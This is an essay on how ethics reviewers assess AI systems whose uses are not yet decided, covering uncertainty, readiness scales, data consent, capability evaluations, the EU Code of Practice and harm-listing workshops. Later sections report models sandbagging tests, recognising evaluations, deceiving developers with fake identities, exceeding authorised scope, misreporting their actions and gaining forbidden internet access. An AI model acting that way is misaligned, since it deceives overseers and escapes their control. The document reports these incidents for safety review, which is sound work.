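A reviewer who forecasts applications will be uncertain about many things, and more research removes only some of that uncertainty. In *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020) imagine computer scientists who must describe how something they have just built might affect society. They compare this task to building a statistical model. The scientists choose which factors to include, estimate how each behaves, and derive possible futures from them. The paper's running example is the use of deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) in an election.

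Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that somebody could obtain. A team's predictions about deepfakes would be wrong if it assumed that true stories spread faster than false ones on social media, because research has found the opposite. The team can reduce this uncertainty by reading the research or talking to people who have run for office. A former candidate might describe being harassed online, which would suggest one way opponents could use a deepfake.

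Ontological uncertainty concerns whether the team has included the right factors. If nobody on the team thinks of social media, better estimates of everything else will not reveal what deepfakes could do there. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend bringing in people from other fields, who may notice what the team has overlooked. They also use "ontological uncertainty" for disagreement about what counts as a bad consequence, such as disagreement over which definition of fairness to apply.

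Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and the variability of human behaviour. For example, whether a particular deepfake goes viral may depend partly on luck, and the team cannot know this in advance, however much it prepares.

An undecided use doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The start-up with a one-page proposal for a talking toy has not chosen the toy's features. Research cannot uncover a choice that nobody has made, and the choice is not a matter of luck, because the founders can make it. A reviewer can ask them to decide, or can assess two versions and recommend one. This is harder with a general-purpose model, because thousands of customers will decide how to use it, but the developer can still rule out some uses in its contracts.

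### Testing the readiness scale on AI

De Jong expects uncertainty to narrow as a technology matures, which is reasonable for many inventions. In a later book chapter, Brey (2017) distinguishes stand-alone technologies, such as escalators and penicillin, from enabling technologies, such as steam engines and integrated circuits. A stand-alone technology yields specific products, often for a single field, while an enabling technology combines with many others and spreads across industries. An escalator will be used to move people between floors, but an integrated circuit could go into a hearing aid or a missile.

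General-purpose AI models are enabling technologies. Releasing one lets more people find uses for it, so the range of possible consequences may grow just as the model reaches the top of the scale. A reviewer who followed de Jong's rule would then focus on outcomes and pay less attention to promises. But the outcomes depend on products that nobody has designed yet, and the developer may still be telling customers what the model will do for them.

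By contrast, the police program's purpose, its users and many of the people it could harm are clear even at the proof-of-concept stage. A reviewer can study how mistaken identification leads to wrongful arrests before the program can draw a usable face. De Jong's framework allows this as an exception if the reviewer justifies it and has some evidence that the program is feasible. But reviewers would have to invoke the exception for many narrow AI projects, since their developers usually start with a task in mind.

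The scale also assumes that somebody chooses a use early. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combine three earlier frameworks into a nine-level readiness scale for AI. A project needs a concrete idea for an application to reach level 2. Level 7 requires a working prototype in its operational environment, but a general-purpose model has no single operational environment.

A defender of de Jong's rule could reply that such a model isn't really mature. Vasquez and colleagues report that researchers for the European Commission found a trade-off between readiness and generality. A system may be fully ready for a narrow task while a more general version is still in basic research, so a readiness level means little until someone specifies what the system should do. By this reasoning, a chatbot might be at level 9 for drafting letters and level 3 for recommending treatment in intensive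 care. De Jong similarly divided quantum technology into computing, communication and sensing.

This reply makes the scale workable, but only for one use at a time. The reviewer has to name a use before looking up the level, and the use has not been decided. The scale can still help a reviewer compare possible uses, for example by showing that letters need a study of outcomes now, while there is too little evidence on treatment for such a study.

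*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, argues that the standard readiness levels give an incomplete picture of whether an AI system is ready. Vasquez and colleagues describe a related framework in which a system must also meet minimum standards for, among other things, its data, its governance and the people who will operate it. Some commercial products at level 9 on the original scale fell to level 1 on this one.

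Vasquez and colleagues likewise cap a project's level at that of its weakest part. If a project's description shows that its right to use the data is unclear, good experimental results cannot make up for that. This rule is sensible for an investor deciding whether a product is ready to sell. It is less useful for choosing an ethical method, because a low score could mean either that the algorithm is untested or that the developer took the data without permission. The reviewer should check the developer's records to settle the question of permission, since neither studying the project's vision nor forecasting its effects would answer it.

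### Choosing by the facts

None of these frameworks bases the choice of method on which facts the reviewer has, but their difficulties with AI are a good reason to do so. De Jong (2026) comes close in *Technological Understanding and Ethics Readiness of Technology*, arguing that ethicists most need to understand what a technology can do and what people may use it for. These two kinds of knowledge may develop together for a quantum sensor, but a reviewer can test what a general-purpose model does today while its uses are still undecided.

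*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) shows how much ethical assessment a few facts can support. When it was written, the first AI assistants had only recently appeared and their eventual form was unclear. It defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. With this definition, the assessment could go ahead without deciding whether an assistant would book holidays or manage someone's savings.

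Gabriel and colleagues could identify a problem about outcomes from the assistants' function alone. If every assistant serves only its own user, everyone may end up worse off than if the assistants had cooperated. For example, each assistant might reserve tables at several restaurants so that its user can choose later. Each user gains a little, but the restaurants fill up with reservations that nobody will keep. The conclusion depends on assistants acting for separate users with competing interests, and it holds in many fields, though how serious the problem would be in any one of them remains open. Gabriel and colleagues also asked what a good assistant would be, which is a question about meaning, so they used both approaches at once.

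They acknowledge that they were written mainly by subject experts, who probably had blind spots, and suggest that participatory and experimental methods could help. A reviewer who knows the system's purpose and can recruit likely users may be able to run an experiment even before the product exists. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes studies in which people respond to a simulated future technology. In some, a hidden human plays the part of a chatbot more capable than any then available. In research on self-driving cars, people as citizens wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that put passengers first. A later online experiment collected more than 40 million decisions from people worldwide.

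Such experiments can also be badly wrong about the future. About twenty years ago, researchers asked the public how comfortable they would be with using nanotechnology to enhance their minds. The technology did not develop in that direction, so the answers were of little use. Rahwan and colleagues therefore suggest studying technologies that have reached at least level 4 on the readiness scale, a small-scale prototype. For AI, they also advise breaking the subject into narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, so even this approach calls for a defined use.

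Maturity is best treated as one more fact about the system, which helps the reviewer judge how much to trust a forecast. It is worth including because a reviewer who works from a list of facts may fill the gaps with guesses, and a low readiness level is a quick warning that the system may never work.

The table below covers six other facts. "Autonomy" means how much the system does without a person's approval. Most reviews will use several rows. For instance, a developer with a finished chatbot can describe its training data but may not be able to describe the people its customers' products will affect. A reviewer can therefore reach a firm conclusion about the data while leaving open the question of how those people will be affected.

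| Fact | If the reviewer knows it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study the outcomes when the system succeeds at its task and when it fails. This gives use-dependent findings. | Study the meaning of what the developer promises, and to whom. This gives findings about the promises, but not about effects. |
| Users | Interview them, or watch them try a mock-up. This gives use-dependent findings. | Analyse the artefact for problems that would arise in almost anyone's hands. This gives use-independent findings, though probably few. |
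| Affected people | Ask them what the system could change for them. This gives use-dependent findings. | Ask people from other fields who might be affected. This gives a list of groups; the effects on each remain an open question. |
| Autonomy | Trace what the system could do before a person intervenes. This gives use-dependent findings. | Compare a version that waits for approval with one that acts alone. This gives a use-dependent finding for each, and the developer can choose. |
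| Data | Check the sources and permissions. This gives use-independent findings about how the developer obtained the data. | Ask the developer for its records. Until they arrive, this is an open question. |
| Deployment setting | Analyse the application with people who know the place. This gives use-dependent findings. | Analyse the technology and the artefact, then try several assumed settings. Findings are use-independent only if no setting could change them. |

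## Reviewing the data, conduct and capabilities already fixed

By the time a system reaches a reviewer, its developer has usually gathered data, paid or recruited people, used electricity and made claims about what the system can do. The eventual use will not change any of this, so a reviewer can start with these facts. A start-up with only a one-page proposal has done less, but a reviewer can examine its plans for the same things.

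Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a checklist for reviewers, written in a project under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. They tried out their training materials in eleven sessions, two of them with experts from the European Commission's ethics appraisal scheme, but did not measure how much the participants learned. Six of the checklist's 27 questions establish the context, such as who will use the system and whom it will affect, and a reviewer may have to leave some of those blank. Most of the questions about data and validation can still be answered. The list is deliberately incomplete, and the reviewer has to add questions about how data workers are paid, how much electricity training uses and who funds the project.

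A finding should stop a project if continuing it would keep wronging somebody, or if the developer has no adequate way to repair the fault. The reviewer can turn most other findings into conditions the project must meet. This follows the test Prégent and Grinbaum used in their training sessions, where some beginners thought any risk of bias was a reason to abandon a system. Participants could recommend abandoning a use if they could explain why the proposed safeguards would not be adequate.

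### Data and consent

The reviewer should find out where each dataset came from, who is in it and what those people agreed to. Prégent and Grinbaum distinguish public, proprietary and newly created datasets. Anyone can obtain a public dataset, but the people in it may not have agreed to how it will be used. For example, someone who posts a holiday photograph has not thereby agreed to help train a face-recognition program.

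A university group building such a program should be able to produce its consent forms, a record that matches the forms to the photographs, and licences for anything it bought or downloaded. The reviewer can also ask the group to show how it would find and remove one person's pictures, since it must be able to do this to honour a request to withdraw. Deleting the files does not undo what a trained program has learned from them, so the group may also have to retrain it.

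Consent is harder to obtain when nobody has decided on a use, because people cannot agree to a purpose that does not exist yet. Prégent and Grinbaum suggest, among other safeguards, documenting the purpose of processing personal data and collecting only what that purpose requires. The group can state a narrow research purpose, such as finding out whether the program recognises faces in poor light. If a company later wants the program for a toy, it has to check whether the volunteers' consent covers toys. The reviewer can establish what the volunteers agreed to, but not yet whether that will be enough for a product.

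Reviewers can also only partly assess representation before the program's use is decided. They can count how many of the photographs show people over seventy, but they can't judge whether that is too few without knowing if anyone will use the program in a care home.

If the paperwork is missing, the group should stop training on the data until somebody finds it. If people refused, or the group had no right to take their pictures, it should give up the data and any program it trained on them. If a developer relies on a legal ground other than consent, the reviewer should ask what the people in the data were told, since a lawful use can still wrong someone who did not know about it.

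### Workers, participants, resources and funding

Annotators are the people who label data for a system to learn from. The checklist covers how the developer selected them and whether they were qualified, which mainly protects the quality of the labels. An ethical review should also cover how the developer treated them. The reviewer can ask for the contract with the labelling firm, a sample of the material, and the hourly pay, counting any unpaid waiting time as hours worked. The reviewer should also try to speak to a few workers without their manager present. Prégent and Grinbaum recommend a policy to protect the well-being of human moderators, and annotators who spend their days labelling violent images need one too.

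If workers are still labelling such images without support, the labelling should stop at once. If they finished months ago, stopping the project would not help them, so the reviewer can instead make it a condition that the developer gives them the pay or care it owes them.

For volunteers in a study, the evidence is a research ethics committee's approval, the consent forms and a log of injuries and complaints. The study should stop if it has no approval or volunteers are not free to leave. Students taught by the lead researcher may not feel free to leave, even if the consent form gives them that right.

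The developer should also report how much computing and electricity it has used and how much the remaining work will need. The electricity already used is gone, so these figures matter mainly for the next training run. If a smaller model would answer the research question just as well, the reviewer can object to training the larger one. Otherwise, the reviewer can state the amount with confidence, but whether it is excessive depends partly on the system's benefits, which may be unknown.

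Funding documents can reveal a use that is missing from the project description. If a police force is paying for a face-recognition prototype, for example, policing is one likely use. The contract should also show who owns the results and who can block their publication. A clause that lets the funder suppress evidence of harm is a reason not to start until the parties remove it. The reviewer should then ask the developer to name the people it expects to benefit and compare them with the people who supply or label the data or take part in the tests. If nobody belongs to both groups, the developer should explain why the arrangement is fair.

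### Whether the scientific claim is valid

Every use of a system relies on it doing what its developer says it does. Suppose the start-up promises that its talking toy will tell from a child's voice whether she is lying. The reviewer should first ask how anybody knew which children in the training recordings were lying. If annotators listened and guessed, the program has learned to predict their guesses, and a high score shows only that it agrees with them.

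Better evidence would be results for children whose recordings were not used in training, and a comparison with a crude method, such as assuming that every child is telling the truth. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets three standards for testing the most advanced models that also suit a claim like this one. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, for example because the sample was large and the test data was not used in training. External validity means the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results with the same data and methods.

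A reviewer can check internal validity and reproducibility without knowing how the system will be used. To check external validity, the reviewer has to at least assume a setting, because recordings made in a booth might resemble those made in a quiet bedroom but not those made on a school bus.

If there is no good evidence that a child's voice reveals lying, the start-up should not build the toy, and any further work should be research into whether the effect exists. If the effect is real but weak, whether to build a product on it depends on the use, because a program that is wrong one time in ten might be acceptable in a party game but not in a custody hearing.

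The choice of reviewers affects whether anyone asks these questions. In Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions, participants with a legal background turned quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. A panel of only lawyers could approve the consent forms for a lie detector without checking whether it works.

### How a capability evaluation works

Some systems are worrying because they work well. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, independent of any particular application. The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with a cyberattack.

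1. **Choose a harmful outcome.** Somebody with little training shuts down a hospital's computer network.
2. **Name the ability it requires.** The attacker has to find a weakness in the hospital's software and use it to break in. The evaluators therefore want to know whether the model can do this, or guide a beginner through it.
3. **Test for that ability.** The evaluators build a practice network, isolated from the internet, and see whether the model can break in. They can also run a "human uplift" study, in which one group of beginners works with the model and another without it.
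4. **Compare the result with a threshold.** Before the test, the developer wrote down what result would count as dangerous, such as breaking into half of the practice networks.
5. **Decide.** Below the threshold, the developer carries on and tests again later. Above it, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or stops.

The second step is easy to get wrong. An attacker might get into the hospital by phoning a staff member and talking them into revealing a password, which takes persuasion rather than skill with software. If the evaluators haven't thought of that, the model can pass their test and still help the attacker.

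The third step can easily underestimate the model's capabilities. If the model refuses a task, somebody else may still find a request that it accepts. Samwald and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers they have in mind. They consider 20 working days a suitable minimum for most evaluations. They also want evaluators to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. Even with these precautions, a low score shows only that these evaluators, with these tools, did not get the model to do the task.

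The threshold in the fourth step depends on how much danger the developer will accept. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. Other developers have comparable policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including the aim of not underestimating a model and conditions for halting development.

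### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, makes capability evaluation part of a longer process. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely through the products built on them. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signing is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

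A developer who signs must first identify the model's risks, including four that are always required: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; people losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks, and Samwald and colleagues give privacy, public mental health and discrimination as examples. Besides the model's abilities, the developer should consider its tendencies and circumstances, such as its number of users, its tools and how closely people will supervise it.

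Next, the developer writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. In the hospital example, a scenario might specify that the attacker has a paid account, little training and software that lets the model run commands on a computer. These details affect the test, because trying the model only in a chat window would not cover that scenario.

To analyse the risk, the developer combines its test results with information that does not come from the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts or the public. It traces how the scenario could unfold, then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

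Finally, the developer uses "tiers" to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines these measurable levels in terms of the model's capabilities, sometimes adding other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the developer has to think in advance about what a more dangerous model would look like. It also has to leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the test, the evaluators may have missed something, and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to take measures such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, then repeat the assessment before going ahead.

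The Code also addresses undecided uses. Its preamble includes the principle that developers should consider the system architecture, other software and computing resources that the model will foreseeably have. These can change what the same model can do. A model that can only write text could describe an attack on the hospital, but with a web browser and permission to run programs, it might carry one out.

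Samwald and colleagues turn this principle into a rule for testing. Evaluators must test a model with the tools and software that its developer is planning or considering for it. They must also test it in the ways people already use similar models, if the developer knows about those uses and cannot rule them out for its own model. For example, if customers routinely connect a rival's model to a browser, the developer has to test its own model with a browser, even if no customer has asked for one. A reviewer of a smaller project can use the same rule to choose which settings to assume.

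Developers must report to the EU's AI Office what they assumed about how people will use the model and build it into systems. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. People outside the AI Office may never see this information because, as CSET points out, developers have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. A hospital that wants to build on the model should therefore ask the developer for its assumptions.

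CSET also observes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to define their criteria in advance, which makes the criteria harder to relax just before a release, but they can still choose lenient ones from the start.

### The criticism of capability evidence

The main criticism of capability evaluation follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a capability becomes a risk only in a particular setting. A model that breaks into a practice network may still pose little danger to a well-defended hospital.

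Tests that leave out the setting can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When staff began using it on a limited scale, they saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test may end before it takes one.

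A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in a real setting. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the results concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

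In their policies, developers treat a capability as a trigger for precautions, not as a complete measure of risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, leads to safeguards but does not measure how many people the model would hurt. The Code's scenarios supply the missing setting, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices fit the Code. Developers also have a practical reason to act before anyone has chosen a product, because safeguards take time to build and a developer who waits may have to build them after attackers have the model.

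This is a good answer when the score is high, as it was for help with biological weapons. It is weaker when the score is low, because the result depends on whether the evaluators tried the right scenarios with the right tools. In 2025, CSET cited a report finding that fewer than half of the firms examined had described substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, and added that even those tests appeared to lack validity. A reviewer should therefore treat a low score as a finding that depends on how the system is used, and list the test's tools, users and safeguards as assumptions.

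### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Some tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI relied on such tests in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

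Both faults matter in almost any job people give an AI system. A user who asks it to book a flight or correct a spreadsheet needs it to keep to the task and report truthfully what it did. The faults are worse in combination, because a user may not discover that the system has exceeded its instructions if it misreports its actions. OpenAI could therefore judge the model without knowing exactly which jobs people would give it. But the company did know that the model was expected to power ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. That setting matters because the same results would be less alarming for a model that could only tell stories.

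If a new model does worse than its predecessor, that is a reason to hold it back. But matching GPT-6 Astra would not have shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe, given what the AI Security Institute found about the earlier model. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It lets a developer do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. A reference model that was on the market before the Code was published need not have gone through the full assessment, although the developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

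Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a private company making it alone. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model, and a competitor might not have held back. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults, and Jackson points out that outsiders have to take its word for this. He wants governments to be able to assess models before release. Until they can, an outside reviewer should at least ask for the test results and proof that the developer set the pass mark beforehand.

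### Harm during development

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet, which it was not supposed to have. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, while it checked the repair and did more testing. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

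*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), the attack showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools.

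No customer was using the model in September, but it could already do harm. It had a task, tools and supervisors, and its computers were connected to a network shared with people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an undeployed system is harmless.

The reviewer can also examine this setting directly. The developer should be able to explain what the system can reach during training and testing, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it. The developer should also write down the assumptions behind its safety argument and have somebody try to disprove them, since a stated assumption can still be false. OpenAI had stated its assumption about internet access, so when that assumption proved false, it could tell which part of its argument had failed.

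OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes a full safety case as a goal, because it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear power. The Code already makes further development, as well as release, conditional on acceptable risk.

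A university group needs much less documentation. If its face-recognition program runs on a computer with no network connection, and its robot limb has an emergency stop, a page may be enough. If the group lets the program search the web for more faces to learn from, the experiment involves strangers, and the reviewer should halt the work until the group has limited what the program can collect and put somebody in charge of switching it off.

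## Listing possible uses, affected people and harms

A reviewer who has checked the developer's conduct and tested the system still doesn't know whom it will affect. When nobody has chosen a setting for the system, the reviewer has to propose several. The reviewer can start from what the system can do, then list ways people might use it, whom each use would affect, and how that use could harm or wrong them.

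Teams tend to start by listing technical faults. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, to list the harms an email summariser might cause, and most began with faults such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage. A list that starts this way can easily miss the harm a system does when it works properly.

### Building the list

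The procedure has four steps.

1. Describe what the system takes in, what it produces and what other tools people could connect it to. Leave out what it is for.
2. List candidate uses, which are plausible uses that nobody has chosen yet. Include some that the developer would welcome, some where a mistake would be costly, and some that are misuse.
3. List the stakeholders for each use, both direct and indirect.
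4. For each stakeholder, trace what the system does, what people do with its output, and how that leads to a harm or a wrong.

A candidate use needs enough detail for the later steps to work. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) describes each use under five headings: the domain, the purpose, the capability, the user who runs the system and the subject it directly affects. For example, in education (domain), a school (user) might match the faces of students (subjects) against a database (capability) to take attendance (purpose). *ExploreGen* also works through 46 domains, because a language model would otherwise mostly list familiar uses, as a group of engineers may well do too.

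*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or feel its effects immediately, from indirect stakeholders, who are connected to direct ones or belong to a wider group. If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, the applicants and the hiring manager are direct stakeholders, while the applicants' families and future applicants are indirect ones.

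The fourth step fails if the reviewer doesn't specify what people do with the output. Buçinca and colleagues ran a pilot test with a system that detects toxic language in employees' emails. When the description didn't say what would happen after a detection, people described ways to misuse the system instead of the harm it might cause, so the researchers added to the description that the system would notify the employee's manager.

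### A worked example: summarising tenants' letters

Suppose a developer has a model that summarizes long texts. It can omit, add or change information, and it can process thousands of documents overnight at little cost. A student might use it on assigned reading, a nurse on a patient's notes, a thief on stolen emails, and a housing association on letters from tenants. The reviewer decides to trace this last use in full.

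Under the five headings, the domain is social housing, the purpose is to decide which repairs to do first, the capability is summarising a letter in one sentence, the user is the association, and the subject is the tenant who wrote the letter. The reviewer then looks for people the headings leave out: the tenant's daughter, who has asthma; the neighbour the tenant complains about in the letter; the repairs officer who will read the summary; and other tenants waiting for repairs.

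Buçinca and colleagues arrange such a list as an "ethical matrix", with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of faulty behaviour. They acknowledge that the matrix misses harms from intended and malicious uses. The table below therefore adds a column for accurate summaries, and the reviewer would trace malicious uses separately.

| Stakeholder | The summary omits something | The summary adds or changes something | The summary is accurate |
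|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | She waits for a repair that nobody has ordered. | An inspector finds no such fault and thinks she lied. | She believed that a person would read her whole letter. |
| Daughter | She goes on sleeping in a damp room. | Workers treat the wrong room. | Her illness becomes easy to look up. |
| Neighbour | The tenant's doubts about who made the noise disappear. | A complaint about noise becomes one about threats. | An old quarrel stays on file in one damaging line. |
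| Repairs officer | She takes the blame for a danger she never saw. | She wastes visits on faults that do not exist. | Her managers double the number of letters she must handle. |
| Other tenants | Their own urgent requests may go missing too. | They wait behind a false emergency. | Those who write bluntly move ahead of those who write politely. |

The reviewer has to develop each cell into a story. In one, a tenant writes two pages, mostly about a broken lift. Near the end she mentions mould in the bedroom and says her daughter coughs at night. The summary reads "Tenant reports broken lift". The officer files it with eleven similar complaints and orders one repair, so nobody visits the flat. The daughter's asthma gets worse, and the tenant loses wages taking her to hospital. When the tenant writes again, the officer sees another complaint about the lift, which has already been repaired.

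This story depends on two assumptions about use: that officers act on the summary without opening the letter, and that tenants have no separate way to report a danger to health. If either is false, somebody may find the mould in time. The finding therefore depends on how the summaries are used. If staff choose repairs from summaries alone, a serious hazard mentioned late in a letter may go unrepaired.

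The reviewer can already test how often the model drops such details by writing some letters and running them through it. A trial in a repairs office could help show whether busy officers would stop opening the letters.

The tenant may also have a complaint even if the summary is perfect and the repair is prompt. If the association let her think a person would read her letter, it wronged her by misleading her, and a more accurate model would not change that.

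### Methods that rely on discussion

Ethicists made lists like this long before language models could help. Nanayakkara and colleagues divide scenario methods into three kinds. Predictive methods forecast what will happen, explorative methods identify what could happen, and normative methods identify how to reach a chosen goal. When a system's use is undecided, a reviewer mainly needs explorative scenarios.

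Techno-moral scenarios explore possible futures, including ones in which a technology may change people's moral views. The Dutch researchers Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding set out the method in 2010. Scenario writers first describe current practices and the moral beliefs behind them. They then introduce the technology and work out what people would argue about, drawing on arguments that recur with new technologies. Finally, they judge how the dispute would plausibly end, and that outcome can become the starting point for another round. Ethicists usually write the scenarios with help from people who know the field, and policymakers or members of the public can then discuss them.

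Tenants today may expect an official who makes decisions about their home to have read their letter. After ten years of officials reading summaries instead, that expectation might seem old-fashioned, and tenants might use their own software to write letters that summarise well. A reviewer who used only the table would miss this change. But each round of the scenario adds another guess, so the later parts are better for raising questions than for supporting findings.

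ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) was a research project that the European Union funded from 2009 to 2011. Its researchers read government and scientific publications to identify information technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years, and chose eleven, including AI and robotics. They then searched the ethics literature for problems with each technology, evaluated what they found and made recommendations to policymakers. The method requires experts and published literature but no product, so a reviewer can use ETICA's results at the start of an assessment. Those results will cover general issues such as privacy, but not specific cases such as a tenant whose letter mentions mould on the second page.

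A Delphi panel also relies on experts. As Nanayakkara and colleagues describe it, the experts answer a questionnaire about the future, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, and then the organisers combine the results. This suits questions on which the experts should converge, but it is less suitable for listing harms, because one person's unusual answer may be the most useful.

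Project teams can use quicker methods. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts two of them for workshops. In one, the Futures Wheel, the team writes the AI use in the centre of a sheet, imagines that it has become common and asks what would happen next. An effect goes on the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. The team then asks the same question about each effect until it has filled three rings.

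In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues asked each team to choose one person its members could relate to and one they could not. At the end of both exercises, the team marks each effect as good, bad or neutral, groups the effects and proposes remedies for the risks.

### Comparing several ideas before choosing one

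A team that has not committed to a product can also compare several options. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents a workshop designed for this. Ideally, the people attending can speak for the financial, technical, user and ethical sides of a project.

Before the workshop, somebody fills in a one-page card for each idea, stating what the system would do, what it would have to infer, what data it would use, and who would pay for it, use it, run it and be affected by it. Working alone, each participant then answers 15 questions about the idea, including its value to users, the harm it could do and what it would cost to build. The facilitator puts the answers side by side and steers the discussion towards the biggest disagreements. Finally, the team plots all the ideas on one chart of risk against benefit.

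Jung and colleagues tried this with 15 professionals in four teams. In 90-minute online sessions, each team sorted six ideas for AI in education. The participants were willing to discuss ethical concerns this early and picked out ideas with low risk and high benefit. But the researchers had chosen the six ideas to vary in risk and benefit, which probably made the good ones easier to spot. No group chose without the cards for comparison, so the study cannot show that the procedure led to better choices.

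A completed form can still leave out people the system would affect, as the sample card in the paper shows. The card describes a system that grades teachers partly from cameras in their classrooms. It lists only teachers under "impacted individuals", although the cameras would also film the pupils.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for an even earlier stage, when a designer is still thinking up ideas. The toolkit includes a library of eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate, with two examples of each. It also has 24 cards about values and harms, and a map on which designers place conflicting values side by side. For the housing association's summaries, for instance, a designer might place the officer's speed next to the tenant's wish for a proper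 hearing.

Designers found the first version, a separate website, awkward to fit into their work, so the researchers moved the toolkit into a whiteboard program that many designers already use. They surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12. Participants found the toolkit clear and valuable, and it encouraged them to think about values and harms. This is good evidence that designers would be willing to use the cards, but the study had no comparison group, so it is only weak evidence that the cards help designers find more harms.

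### Listing with language models

*RiskLens* (2026) still includes AHA!, ExploreGen and Farsight among the tools for anticipating harm, but their user studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models now obsolete. The figures for what the software produced are therefore out of date. The findings about how people used the lists are more likely to still hold.

AHA! starts from a description of how an organisation will use an AI system. A language model suggests stakeholders, and the software writes a short, unfinished second-person story for each cell of the ethical matrix. In the experiments, 98 paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 completed stories about AI systems used for hiring, lending, moderating social media, monitoring staff emails and diagnosing disease.

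This produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged only 7 percent of them to be nonsense or not harms. For staff emails, the workers and GPT-3 each found about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and together they found 19. The workers wrote more about reputation, legal trouble and stereotypes, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities.

Buçinca and colleagues then interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, who first listed harms unaided and then looked through the list AHA! had produced. All nine found harms on it that made sense and that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten that moderating content is stressful for the moderators. The study had no comparison group using a different method, so the interviews show that AHA! can add to a specialist's own list, but not that it adds more than a good colleague would.

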